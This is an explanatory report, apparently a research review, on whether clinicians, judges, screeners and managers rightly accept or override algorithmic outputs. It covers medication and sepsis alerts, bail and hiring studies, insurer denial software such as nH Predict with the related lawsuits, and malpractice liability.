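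Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In the paired-note tests by Fox and colleagues, one model scored the faulty note lower in 93.9% of pairs when the researchers had constructed the error, but in 82.7% when the error came from a physician-curated collection. This was a test of a model, so it only suggests that people would show the same difference. A real note may also contain several errors, and finding one could make a doctor more alert to others or convince her that she has finished checking.

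Many of these results also come from older models. GPT-4o generated the advice in the Pakistan and Kenya studies, the invented statements that junior clinicians looked at, and the suggestions in the Spanish consultations. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, which a clinic could download for free and run on its own computers. With GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, so doctors using that version would have seen fewer errors. The experiments do not show whether they would also have caught a smaller share of those errors.

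The age of the model matters less in trials with planted errors, because the researchers choose the mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, put deliberate errors into three of six recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, which suggests that doctors without warnings were still missing errors they could have caught. But the relevance of such trials to practice depends on whether the planted errors resemble those that current models make. Swapping one diagnosis for another, for example, may create an error very different from a subtle misreading of a long patient record.

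*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. This caution is fair for the exact percentages but less persuasive as a reason to doubt the general finding, since radiologists, physicians and students all did worse with wrong advice than with right advice in experiments with quite different designs.

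There is still little evidence from ordinary clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinical care, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot with those of doctors whose patients had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison did not test what they did when an assessment was wrong, and a doctor who copied nothing may have caught the errors or may not have read the assessment.

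## When practitioners override, are they right?

Hospitals, courts and employers have recorded overrides for decades, because a practitioner who rejects an output usually leaves a trace, such as an unchanged prescription or a jailed defendant whom the software recommended releasing. Judging whether the practitioner was right is much harder, because someone has to establish what the correct decision would have been.

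### What an override has to achieve

Overriding helps when the practitioner's decisions in the cases she overrides do less harm than the system's outputs would have done. If every mistake were equally bad, she would only have to be right more often than the system in those cases. A doctor who is less accurate than the software overall can therefore still improve on its results by overriding it in cases where she is more likely to be right.

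net benefit of overriding = harm if she had followed every output she overrode − harm from what she did instead

Suppose software recommends doses of a blood thinner, and doctors order a different dose 100 times. Experts later work out the right dose for each patient and score the harm of each mistake.

| | Overrides | Harm per case from the software's dose | Harm per case from the doctor's dose | Total harm if followed | Total harm as overridden |
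|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, software wrong | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Software right, doctor wrong | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 15 |
| All overrides | 100 | | | 90 | 115 |

The doctors were right more than twice as often as the software, but their overrides did more harm than good. The software's mistakes might have led to an extra blood test, while the doctors' mistakes left some patients at risk of a stroke. If each of the doctors' 25 mistakes had scored 3 instead of 4, the two totals would have been equal. When both were wrong, the doctors halved the harm by getting closer to the correct dose, but a simple count of who was right would leave these cases out.

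Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals collect this kind of evidence before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would write down a diagnosis and plan, the model would work from the same information, and assessors would score both against a standard set in advance. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. In the 140 cases where only one is wrong, a clinician who always insisted on her own view would be right 60 times and wrong 80. To do better than the model, she would have to override it selectively.

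If the clinician's and the model's errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong in only about seven of the 1,000 cases. The higher figure of 15 implies that some cases are hard for both. When both give the same wrong answer, there is no override to study. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases, so most of the evidence comes from reviewers who judged overrides afterwards.

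### Medication alerts

Doctors have rejected most warnings from prescribing software since researchers began counting them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers in these studies, often pharmacists or doctors, judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

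The type of alert accounts for much of this variation. In a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, which the review includes, 92% of overrides of allergy alerts were appropriate, compared with 12% each for alerts about drug interactions and kidney function. But the same type of alert can be useful in one setting and useless in another. In an intensive care study, prescribers overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and reviewers agreed with 87.5% of the overrides they examined. The same prescribers overrode 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older people, and reviewers agreed with 14.3% of those overrides. That last figure rests on few cases, but it shows that a low override rate does not mean the overrides are sound.

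In the Seoul emergency department study that counted repeat prescriptions as overrides, a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*). They considered only 28 (7.3%) appropriate for the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers thought they were right in 340 cases and wrong in 15.

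The doctors were right far more often than the software. However, their overrides would have done more harm than good if wrongly ignoring an alert was more than about 23 times as harmful as wrongly obeying one (340 ÷ 15). A drug overdose in a patient with failing kidneys could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary change to someone else's dose. The doctors did distinguish between alerts, overriding 96% of the unsound ones, but they also overrode 15 of the 28 sound ones (54%).

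These figures are less certain than they look. Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers frequently disagreed about whether a doctor's response was appropriate. Their agreement scored 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, agreement scored between 0.79 and 0.97.

### Bad alerts or careless users

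A high override rate can result from bad alerts, careless users or both:

override rate = (share of alerts that are sound × share of sound alerts overridden) + (share that are unsound × share of unsound alerts overridden)

At the Seoul hospital, the override rate was (7.3% × 54%) + (92.7% × 96%), or about 93%. A hypothetical second hospital would have the same rate if its doctors dismissed 93% of alerts without reading them. If half of its alerts were sound, only half of those overrides would be right, compared with about 96% in Seoul. The Seoul hospital needs better alerts, while the second would need to find out why its doctors had stopped reading them.

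*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts that an Alabama hospital's software produced in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. They had good reason to override many, since only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded.

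The researchers suggest that the hospital might safely switch off between 52% and 70% of these alerts, because the patients had presumably tolerated the drug. But prescribers seem to have been overriding alerts out of habit. They overrode 98.8% of alerts even when the hospital had no record of giving the patient that drug, and 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. These rates should have been noticeably lower if prescribers had been weighing each patient's history. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that the overrides may have been automatic. Physicians at the hospital told them that colleagues often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason from the menu, such as the default.

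Other studies suggest that even frequent overriders are often right. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides by the primary care staff who overrode interaction alerts most, and reviewers judged 68.2% of them appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change after only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of all the alerts were for one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The pharmacists may not have endorsed every prescription they didn't recommend changing, but their few recommendations suggest that many of the "very severe" warnings were not urgent.

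### When "will monitor" is the reason

One of the most common reasons prescribers give for overriding an alert is that they will monitor the patient. Reviewers often accept this reason as appropriate, so the value of the override depends on whether anyone does the monitoring.

Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, followed 154 patients in Geneva whose prescribers had overridden a warning about QT prolongation. Some drug combinations lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and can cause a dangerous heart rhythm. Within a week, 138 of the patients (90%) had an ECG. Doctors changed the drugs of only three patients, after their ECGs had shown markedly long QT intervals.

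The alerts may not have prompted most of these ECGs, because only five had QT risk as the stated reason and 66 had no stated reason. Hospitals often perform ECGs on older patients anyway. None of the patients developed the dangerous rhythm, which is consistent with prescribers being right to continue the drugs. But the complication is rare, and finding no cases among 154 patients would not be surprising even if the true rate were close to 2%.

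The alerts were also poorly targeted. The software counted as-needed drugs even when patients had not recently taken them. If it had excluded as-needed drugs, 72 of the 154 alerts would not have appeared.

More direct evidence of harm comes from studies that looked for injuries caused by drugs. Only five of the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues did so, and all five found more injuries after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite research that found a sixfold increase in risk. These findings are associations, but they suggest that the reviewers' judgments reflect real differences in safety.

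### How alert fatigue develops

Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss alerts after receiving too many, especially when few are useful. Solan describes a two-year-old boy whose record listed an allergy to sulfonamide antibiotics. Staff overrode more than 100 allergy alerts to give him other medicines. When a new allergy was added to the record, they missed the relevant warning among the rest, and he kept receiving an unsuitable drug. The confusion contributed to his decline, and he later died.

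Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is that clinicians receive more information than they can sort through. The other is that they gradually stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. The researchers examined about 1.3 million reminders, such as those about vaccines, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and 2013.

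The results supported the first explanation. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Seeing more patients made no clear difference. Clinicians also did not steadily lose interest in six newly introduced reminders, as the second explanation predicts they would. However, the paper cites another study in which responses to a new alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

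The median clinician in the New York study received about 1,000 drug alerts in a typical year and accepted almost none, so the study could show little about what made clinicians accept fewer. Earlier research had also found no relationship between the number of drug alerts and the share overridden. Fatigue may explain some overrides, but poor alerts could produce very high override rates even among clinicians who receive only a few.

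In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some clinicians said that useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on alerts. Such staff may feel comfortable with the system while getting no protection from it.

Fewer and more specific alerts seem to help. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* describes a machine-learning system that issued alerts for 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and prescribers accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. However, some recommendations only asked the doctor to add a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to accept than advice to change a drug. The acceptance rate also does not show how many of the rejected recommendations were right.

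### Sepsis alerts in use

Clinicians respond to some sepsis alerts far more often than others. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they recorded an assessment for 89% of 31,591 alerts from TREWS and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023. TREWS's developers had involved nurses and intensive care doctors in its design, but the systems and hospitals differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to this alone.

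Neither figure shows whether the clinicians were right. Clinicians at the second health system ignored most alerts, so there may have been no judgment to assess. With TREWS, clinicians decided for themselves whether the patient had sepsis. If researchers used those decisions as the standard, every dismissal would be correct by definition.

Looking only at patients who turned out to have sepsis avoids this circularity. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of 6,877 such patients in five hospitals that used TREWS. When clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, the risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for differences between patients. Dismissing a correct alert may therefore be very harmful, although part of the difference, as with the earlier antibiotics, could arise because clinicians responded faster to clearer cases.

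Clinicians may also avoid considerable harm by dismissing false alerts, but these studies did not measure it. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis pop-ups accurate or informative.

Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while, which in effect rejects later outputs before the model produces them. Tuttle and colleagues modelled the effect of muting on the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found that its AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off false alerts early. A nurse who sensibly mutes one may then miss the alert that comes when the patient is becoming seriously ill.

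### Judges, call screeners and managers

Courts and employers can see how some overrides turned out, but not others. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score, the court finds out whether he returns for trial, but if she jails a defendant despite a low one, nobody learns what he would have done. Counting only known outcomes would therefore reveal her mistakes only when she was lenient.

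*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and the outcomes for those whom lenient judges release help to show what would have happened to those whom strict judges detain. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

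An average across all the judges would have hidden the skilled minority. The result shows that being a judge does not guarantee overriding well, though not that courts should ban overrides. To preserve the good overrides, a court would need each judge's record over many cases.

Two earlier studies examined Kentucky, which from 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment in every bail decision. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson used data on more than a million criminal cases and found that the law increased releases only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a similar white defendant with the same moderate score. Judges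 may have known facts about defendants that the score left out, but those facts would justify the pattern only if they differed systematically by race.

Child protection offers a more encouraging example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's records.

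This shows that people can notice when an output conflicts with other evidence. It does not show that every override protected a child, because the researchers compared the displayed scores with corrected scores, which can also be wrong, and the county often cannot observe what would have happened in families it did not investigate. A later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), found a 9% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases staff investigated, compared with 20% if staff had followed the algorithm alone. Overrides in Kentucky widened a racial gap, whereas judgment in Allegheny County narrowed one, though a narrower gap does not prove that individual decisions were better.

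Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that used a test to grade applicants for low-skilled service jobs as green, yellow or red. Introducing the test increased the time that new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overruled the test, choosing a lower-graded applicant over a higher-graded one, hired workers who left sooner.

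Employers never see how most rejected applicants would have performed, so the researchers also looked at green applicants whom managers passed over at first but hired later. These workers stayed longer than the yellow applicants the managers had chosen over them. Tenure is only one measure of a good hire, but it mattered to these firms because they lost workers quickly.

The hotline staff may have done better because they checked the score against concrete evidence about the family. A hiring manager who overrules a test may rely on little more than an impression from an interview. The software in all these studies was much simpler than today's language models, which give reasons as well as scores and could make practitioners' overrides better or worse.

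### Training systems on overrides

If practitioners sometimes know better than a system, their overrides could be used to improve it. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose a way to do this, based on a method that AI companies use to train language models. In that method, people compare two answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. A doctor who replaces a recommended treatment has also made a comparison, and the patient's later health may show whether the doctor's choice was right.

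The paper, from a company called Altitude, divides overrides by their cause, because each cause calls for a different response:

- The clinician knows something that the system does not, so the system needs more information.
- The clinician has the same information but disagrees, so the recommendation may need to change.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act, so the system should learn nothing about the treatment.
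- A local rule requires something else, so the system needs to take that rule into account.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, so she needs support.

The main danger in learning from overrides is that clinicians may reject good advice because they lack experience with the treatment. Suppose a system recommends that primary care clinicians prescribe an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that reduces hospital admissions for heart failure. Of 50 clinicians, 35 have little experience with the drug and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead, while 15 experienced clinicians accept the advice. A system that counts each response equally would learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug, even though the recommendation was right. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

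Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill in each area of medicine and give more weight to the responses of skilled clinicians. Whether this works depends on how much more weight those responses get. In a simple weighted vote, the 15 experienced clinicians could outvote the 35 inexperienced ones only if each experienced clinician's response counted for more than 2.3 times an inexperienced one's (35 ÷ 15).

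Estimating skill is also partly circular, because the system would rate clinicians as more capable if their decisions matched what it already predicted. A doctor who was right to disagree could be classed as unskilled and given less influence. The paper proposes checking the system's preferences against what later happened to patients. This would help, but the outcomes are hard to interpret. A patient who goes into hospital after a referral might have gone in anyway, and doctors may refer their sickest patients more often.

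Once the system stops making a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, so the usual feedback can no longer reveal the mistake. The override rate would fall, making the system seem better. Switching off the allergy alerts in Alabama carries a similar risk, because the hospital would no longer record how prescribers responded to them. In Seoul, silencing every alert in the sample would have removed 354 unsound warnings, but also the 13 sound ones that doctors had heeded.

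Singh and colleagues recommend tracking the advice a system has stopped giving, comparing it with clinical guidelines, and occasionally showing clinicians recommendations that the system now ranks low. They developed the proposal while working on a live system but have not yet published test results. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, reports that software which suppresses alerts based on each prescriber's past responses has proved feasible at single sites. This does not show that the software suppresses the right alerts, because software that learned to silence every alert a careless doctor ignored would also be feasible.

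## What does it cost a practitioner to reject an output, or to accept it?

A doctor can usually override a medication alert by leaving the prescription as it is, whereas obeying the alert means stopping to change a drug or a dose. But a doctor who reviews denials for an insurance company can often approve the software's recommendation with a click, while rejecting it means opening the patient's file and explaining her decision. Managers may also judge practitioners by their speed or by how often they agree with a system, and a court may judge them by what happened to the patient.

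### Making agreement the easy choice

Small differences in effort add up over a shift. Suppose a pharmacist receives 60 recommendations and thinks 15 are wrong. If each rejection takes four minutes, because she has to write an explanation and call the prescriber, rejecting all 15 takes an hour. Accepting them takes no extra time. Her employer may have a good reason to collect explanations, such as finding faults in the software, but requiring them only for rejections gives a busy pharmacist an incentive to agree and leaves no record of why she accepted the other 45.

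When managers track how often staff agree with an algorithm, staff have another reason not to reject its outputs, because a nurse who is right to disagree can look worse on her monthly report than one who never checks. This pressure is strongest when managers also set a target, as the American company naviHealth reportedly did for the length of patients' stays in nursing homes.

### Denials in batches

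Health insurers employ doctors to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. When software recommends a denial, a reviewer who accepts the output saves the insurer money, but if the output is wrong, the patient bears the consequences.

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis. Patients suing the company allege that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered by a former Cigna official who now criticises the industry. ProPublica gives a similar rate of 1.2 seconds per denial, for 300,000 denials over two months. The reviews would have taken 100 hours in total at that speed, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 70 doctors working full time for the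 two months. A doctor who insisted on five minutes would have finished fewer than 100 claims a day, a number her colleagues could get through in two minutes.

Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review comes after treatment. The patient may still have to pay the bill. The court has not yet decided whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone affected. A *Minute Order* (2026) gave Cigna until 23 December 2026 to file its arguments against that.

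### Predicted stays at naviHealth

NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that the US government funds for older and disabled people. UnitedHealth Group, the largest insurer in that market, bought the company in 2020. The news site STAT investigated naviHealth's software, nH Predict, in articles reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. The software uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to find similar people in a database of six million patients, and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

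The algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, although her notes showed that she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the prediction in concluding that she no longer qualified for cover. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

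Even an accurate prediction of this kind would be a poor reason to stop paying. If similar patients stay 16.6 days on average, many of them need longer, and Walter's notes showed that she did. The software predicted that another woman, Dolores Millam, would recover from a broken leg in 15 days, although her doctor had told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks. A reviewer could see this conflict without special expertise.

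The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) reports STAT's finding that NaviHealth told its case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm projected, and later within 1%. When employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. The reporters add in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* that employees who did not stay close to the predictions could lose their jobs.

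A 1% target leaves a case manager little room. Suppose she has 100 patients, each with a predicted stay of 16.6 days. If the target applies to the group, she has 16.6 spare days to share among them. A single patient who needs twice the predicted time uses up all of those days, and any further extension has to be offset by another patient going home earlier than predicted.

The company disputes this account. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a spokesperson for Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, who said that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". Even if that is true of the software, staff will treat an estimate as a limit if managers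 discipline them for exceeding it.

### What the courts have decided so far

UnitedHealthcare stopped covering care for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle, after about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), federal Medicare law ruled out several claims, but the breach of contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends largely on whether they did.

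UnitedHealth told the court that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs were relying on a "faulty premise". The court left that question for later, but ordered the company to hand over records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce documents about its internal oversight of the software, though not the source code. The personnel records could show directly what consequences employees faced for disagreeing with a prediction, which is normally hard for outsiders to learn.

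The same order cites a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, so the figure does not measure how much the predictions contributed.

In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) required the parties to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. A later *Scheduling Order* (2026) records a hearing on 1 September at which the court let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs more time for their expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for the other steps. Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit and has until 13 January 2027 to respond to the request for a class action, according to a *Scheduling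 Order* (2026) in that case.

The 90% error rate that news reports often attribute to nH Predict comes from the Lokken complaint, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If those figures are right, about 998 of every 1,000 denials were never tested. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%.

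Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so roughly 300,000 denials were reversed and about 2.8 million were never appealed. The low appeal rate matters more for reviewers' incentives than the high success rate. Because few denials are appealed, a reviewer who wrongly accepts a recommendation to deny care will seldom hear about it, while one who rejects a recommendation may have to explain it to her manager that month.

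### Laws that require a clinician's own judgment

Some states have responded by regulating the review itself. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision, and the reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. An insurer's software also must not base its determination solely on data about groups of patients, and a length of stay calculated from similar people fits that description.

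Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. Knight reports in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article produced by the company CureIS Healthcare, that the law requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on another source's recommendation. The word "individually" seems to rule out approving cases in batches. Knight describes this practice at large insurers, where reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve them together, and the system records a name and a time.

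Both laws would make a one-second review hard to defend, but neither, as described here, sets a minimum review time or prohibits targets for agreeing with the software. A medical director could spend a minute on every file and still be under pressure from a manager who expects stays to match the predictions. Proving that she relied "solely" on the software would be difficult, because she could always cite something else in the file. Knight adds that many insurers can't reconstruct the data and rules behind an old decision, in which case an investigator could not tell what information she had.

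The state laws may also not apply to the Medicare Advantage plans whose use of nH Predict caused controversy. Federal law displaces much state regulation of these plans, which is why the Lokken plaintiffs lost several claims. Since 2024, Medicare's own rules have required the plans to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria. The federal government would have to enforce those rules, and a patient in California could not simply rely on SB 1120.

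### Call times and scores at Kaiser

Practitioners who treat patients also face this kind of pressure. Kaiser Permanente, a health system with more than nine million patients in California, employs nurses to give advice by telephone. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticised them for calls longer than 15 minutes, and that call times affected their monthly scores (*Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care*, 2026). Another nurse described an unwritten 12-minute rule to KFF Health News. Pa Vue, a nurse and union representative, said she had seen colleagues score lower after going against the software's recommendation on professional grounds. Her own score fell after she repeated advice to a patient who she feared had a heart problem.

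In these accounts, a nurse who rejects the software's advice is worse off in two ways. She has to ask more questions first, which makes the call longer, and she then loses marks for departing from the advice. A nurse who follows the advice avoids both.

Kaiser denies using average call times to assess its staff. It says that the tools in its call centres support quality assurance and that people review and oversee them. The evidence against Kaiser is also incomplete. The nurses rarely learn what happens to their callers, one said she had not seen anyone dismissed for long calls, and a public records request in 2024 found no patient complaints against Kaiser about call times. Timing calls also has a legitimate purpose, since every extra minute with one patient keeps another waiting. But if nurses do lose marks for justified disagreement, the scoring would not be a good measure of their work,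 even if it shortened waits.

Kaiser's therapists complain instead that no clinician sees some of the outputs. They held a one-day strike in March 2026, and about 23,000 nurses joined in sympathy. According to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, the therapists' union said that staff who needed only a high school diploma had replaced licensed clinicians in screening callers, and that patients could instead answer a few questions in an app. In a complaint to regulators in July, the union, NUHW (2026), alleged that an algorithm recommends levels of mental health care from multiple-choice answers without any clinician's oversight. One therapist told CalMatters that people with depression often play down their symptoms, which a questionnaire may miss.

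Kaiser accused the union of spreading a "false narrative" about technology replacing jobs. Kaiser said it had doubled its mental health workforce in ten years and had never laid off mental health clinicians in Northern California. It also said that AI does not make care decisions, and denied that the screening tool uses AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions. That denial does not settle the whole dispute, because a fixed questionnaire without AI could still send a severely depressed patient to the wrong level of care.

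The therapists want Kaiser to pledge in their contract that AI will assist and not replace them, as it has in their colleagues' contract in Southern California. Kaiser told the Los Angeles Times that it had instead offered to bargain whenever new AI changes working conditions (*Kaiser workers launch war against AI*, 2026). KALW's *Kaiser nurses picket over staffing and AI* (2026) reported that nurses picketed 22 Kaiser sites on 1 September to demand better staffing and a say in how Kaiser uses AI. Kaiser replied that it meets or exceeds the state's staffing rules.

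Kaiser has already given some of its workers that voice. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes a 2025 agreement with a group of unions representing 62,000 staff, which gives them input at every stage, from choosing problems for AI to solve to designing tools and training employees. The agreement shows that Kaiser can accept negotiated limits on its discretion, but not whether an advice nurse will lose marks for rejecting a recommendation.

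### What a patient would have to prove

Legal liability is less common than a poor monthly score but much more serious. To win a malpractice case, a patient generally must show that the practitioner fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The system's output is therefore only part of the evidence. The table shows the usual result for each of the four possible combinations, assuming that a practitioner who rejects a wrong output does the right thing instead.

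| | The output was right | The output was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepted it** | No injury from the decision, so normally no claim | The patient may be injured. She is liable if a competent colleague would have rejected the output |
| **She rejected it** | The patient may be injured. She is liable if a competent colleague would have followed the output | No injury from the decision, so normally no claim |

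Whether a claim arises from rejecting an output or accepting one, the court asks what a competent practitioner would have done. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (*JAMA*, 2019), the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen also distinguish between outputs that recommend standard care and outputs that recommend something else. A doctor who provides standard care is generally safe from liability, even if the software recommended an unusual treatment that would have been better, but one who follows the software in departing from standard care risks liability if the patient is harmed. They conclude that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they already planned to do.

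That could be bad for patients, because the treatment that harms more of them can carry less legal risk for the doctor. Suppose the usual dose of a drug would harm ten patients in 100, and software recommends an unusual dose that would harm five. If the doctor follows the software, each of the five injured patients can argue that she departed from accepted practice. If she gives everyone the usual dose, ten are injured, but she can answer that any competent doctor would have done the same.

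The incentive may change as more doctors use these programs. Once most competent doctors use a particular program to read scans, a doctor who ignores it might fall below the standard of care. Courts often rely on expert witnesses to establish what competent doctors do, so during the transition two experts could honestly disagree about whether rejecting the same output was careless.

### How mock jurors judge the choice

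In the United States, juries decide many malpractice trials, and jurors may not reason as legal scholars do. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Each read a story in which an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual drug dose, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave her no comparable protection.

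The jurors in this experiment evidently cared about standard care, but they also gave some weight to following the AI. Doctors may therefore face less legal risk from accepting unusual advice than Price and colleagues suggested. The experiment does not rule out that risk, since an accepted recommendation can still turn out badly and a real plaintiff's lawyer would call an expert to condemn it.

In one scenario from *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist overlooked bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with about 73% when an AI system had detected the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% sided with the patient, a difference from the 56% that could be due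 to chance.

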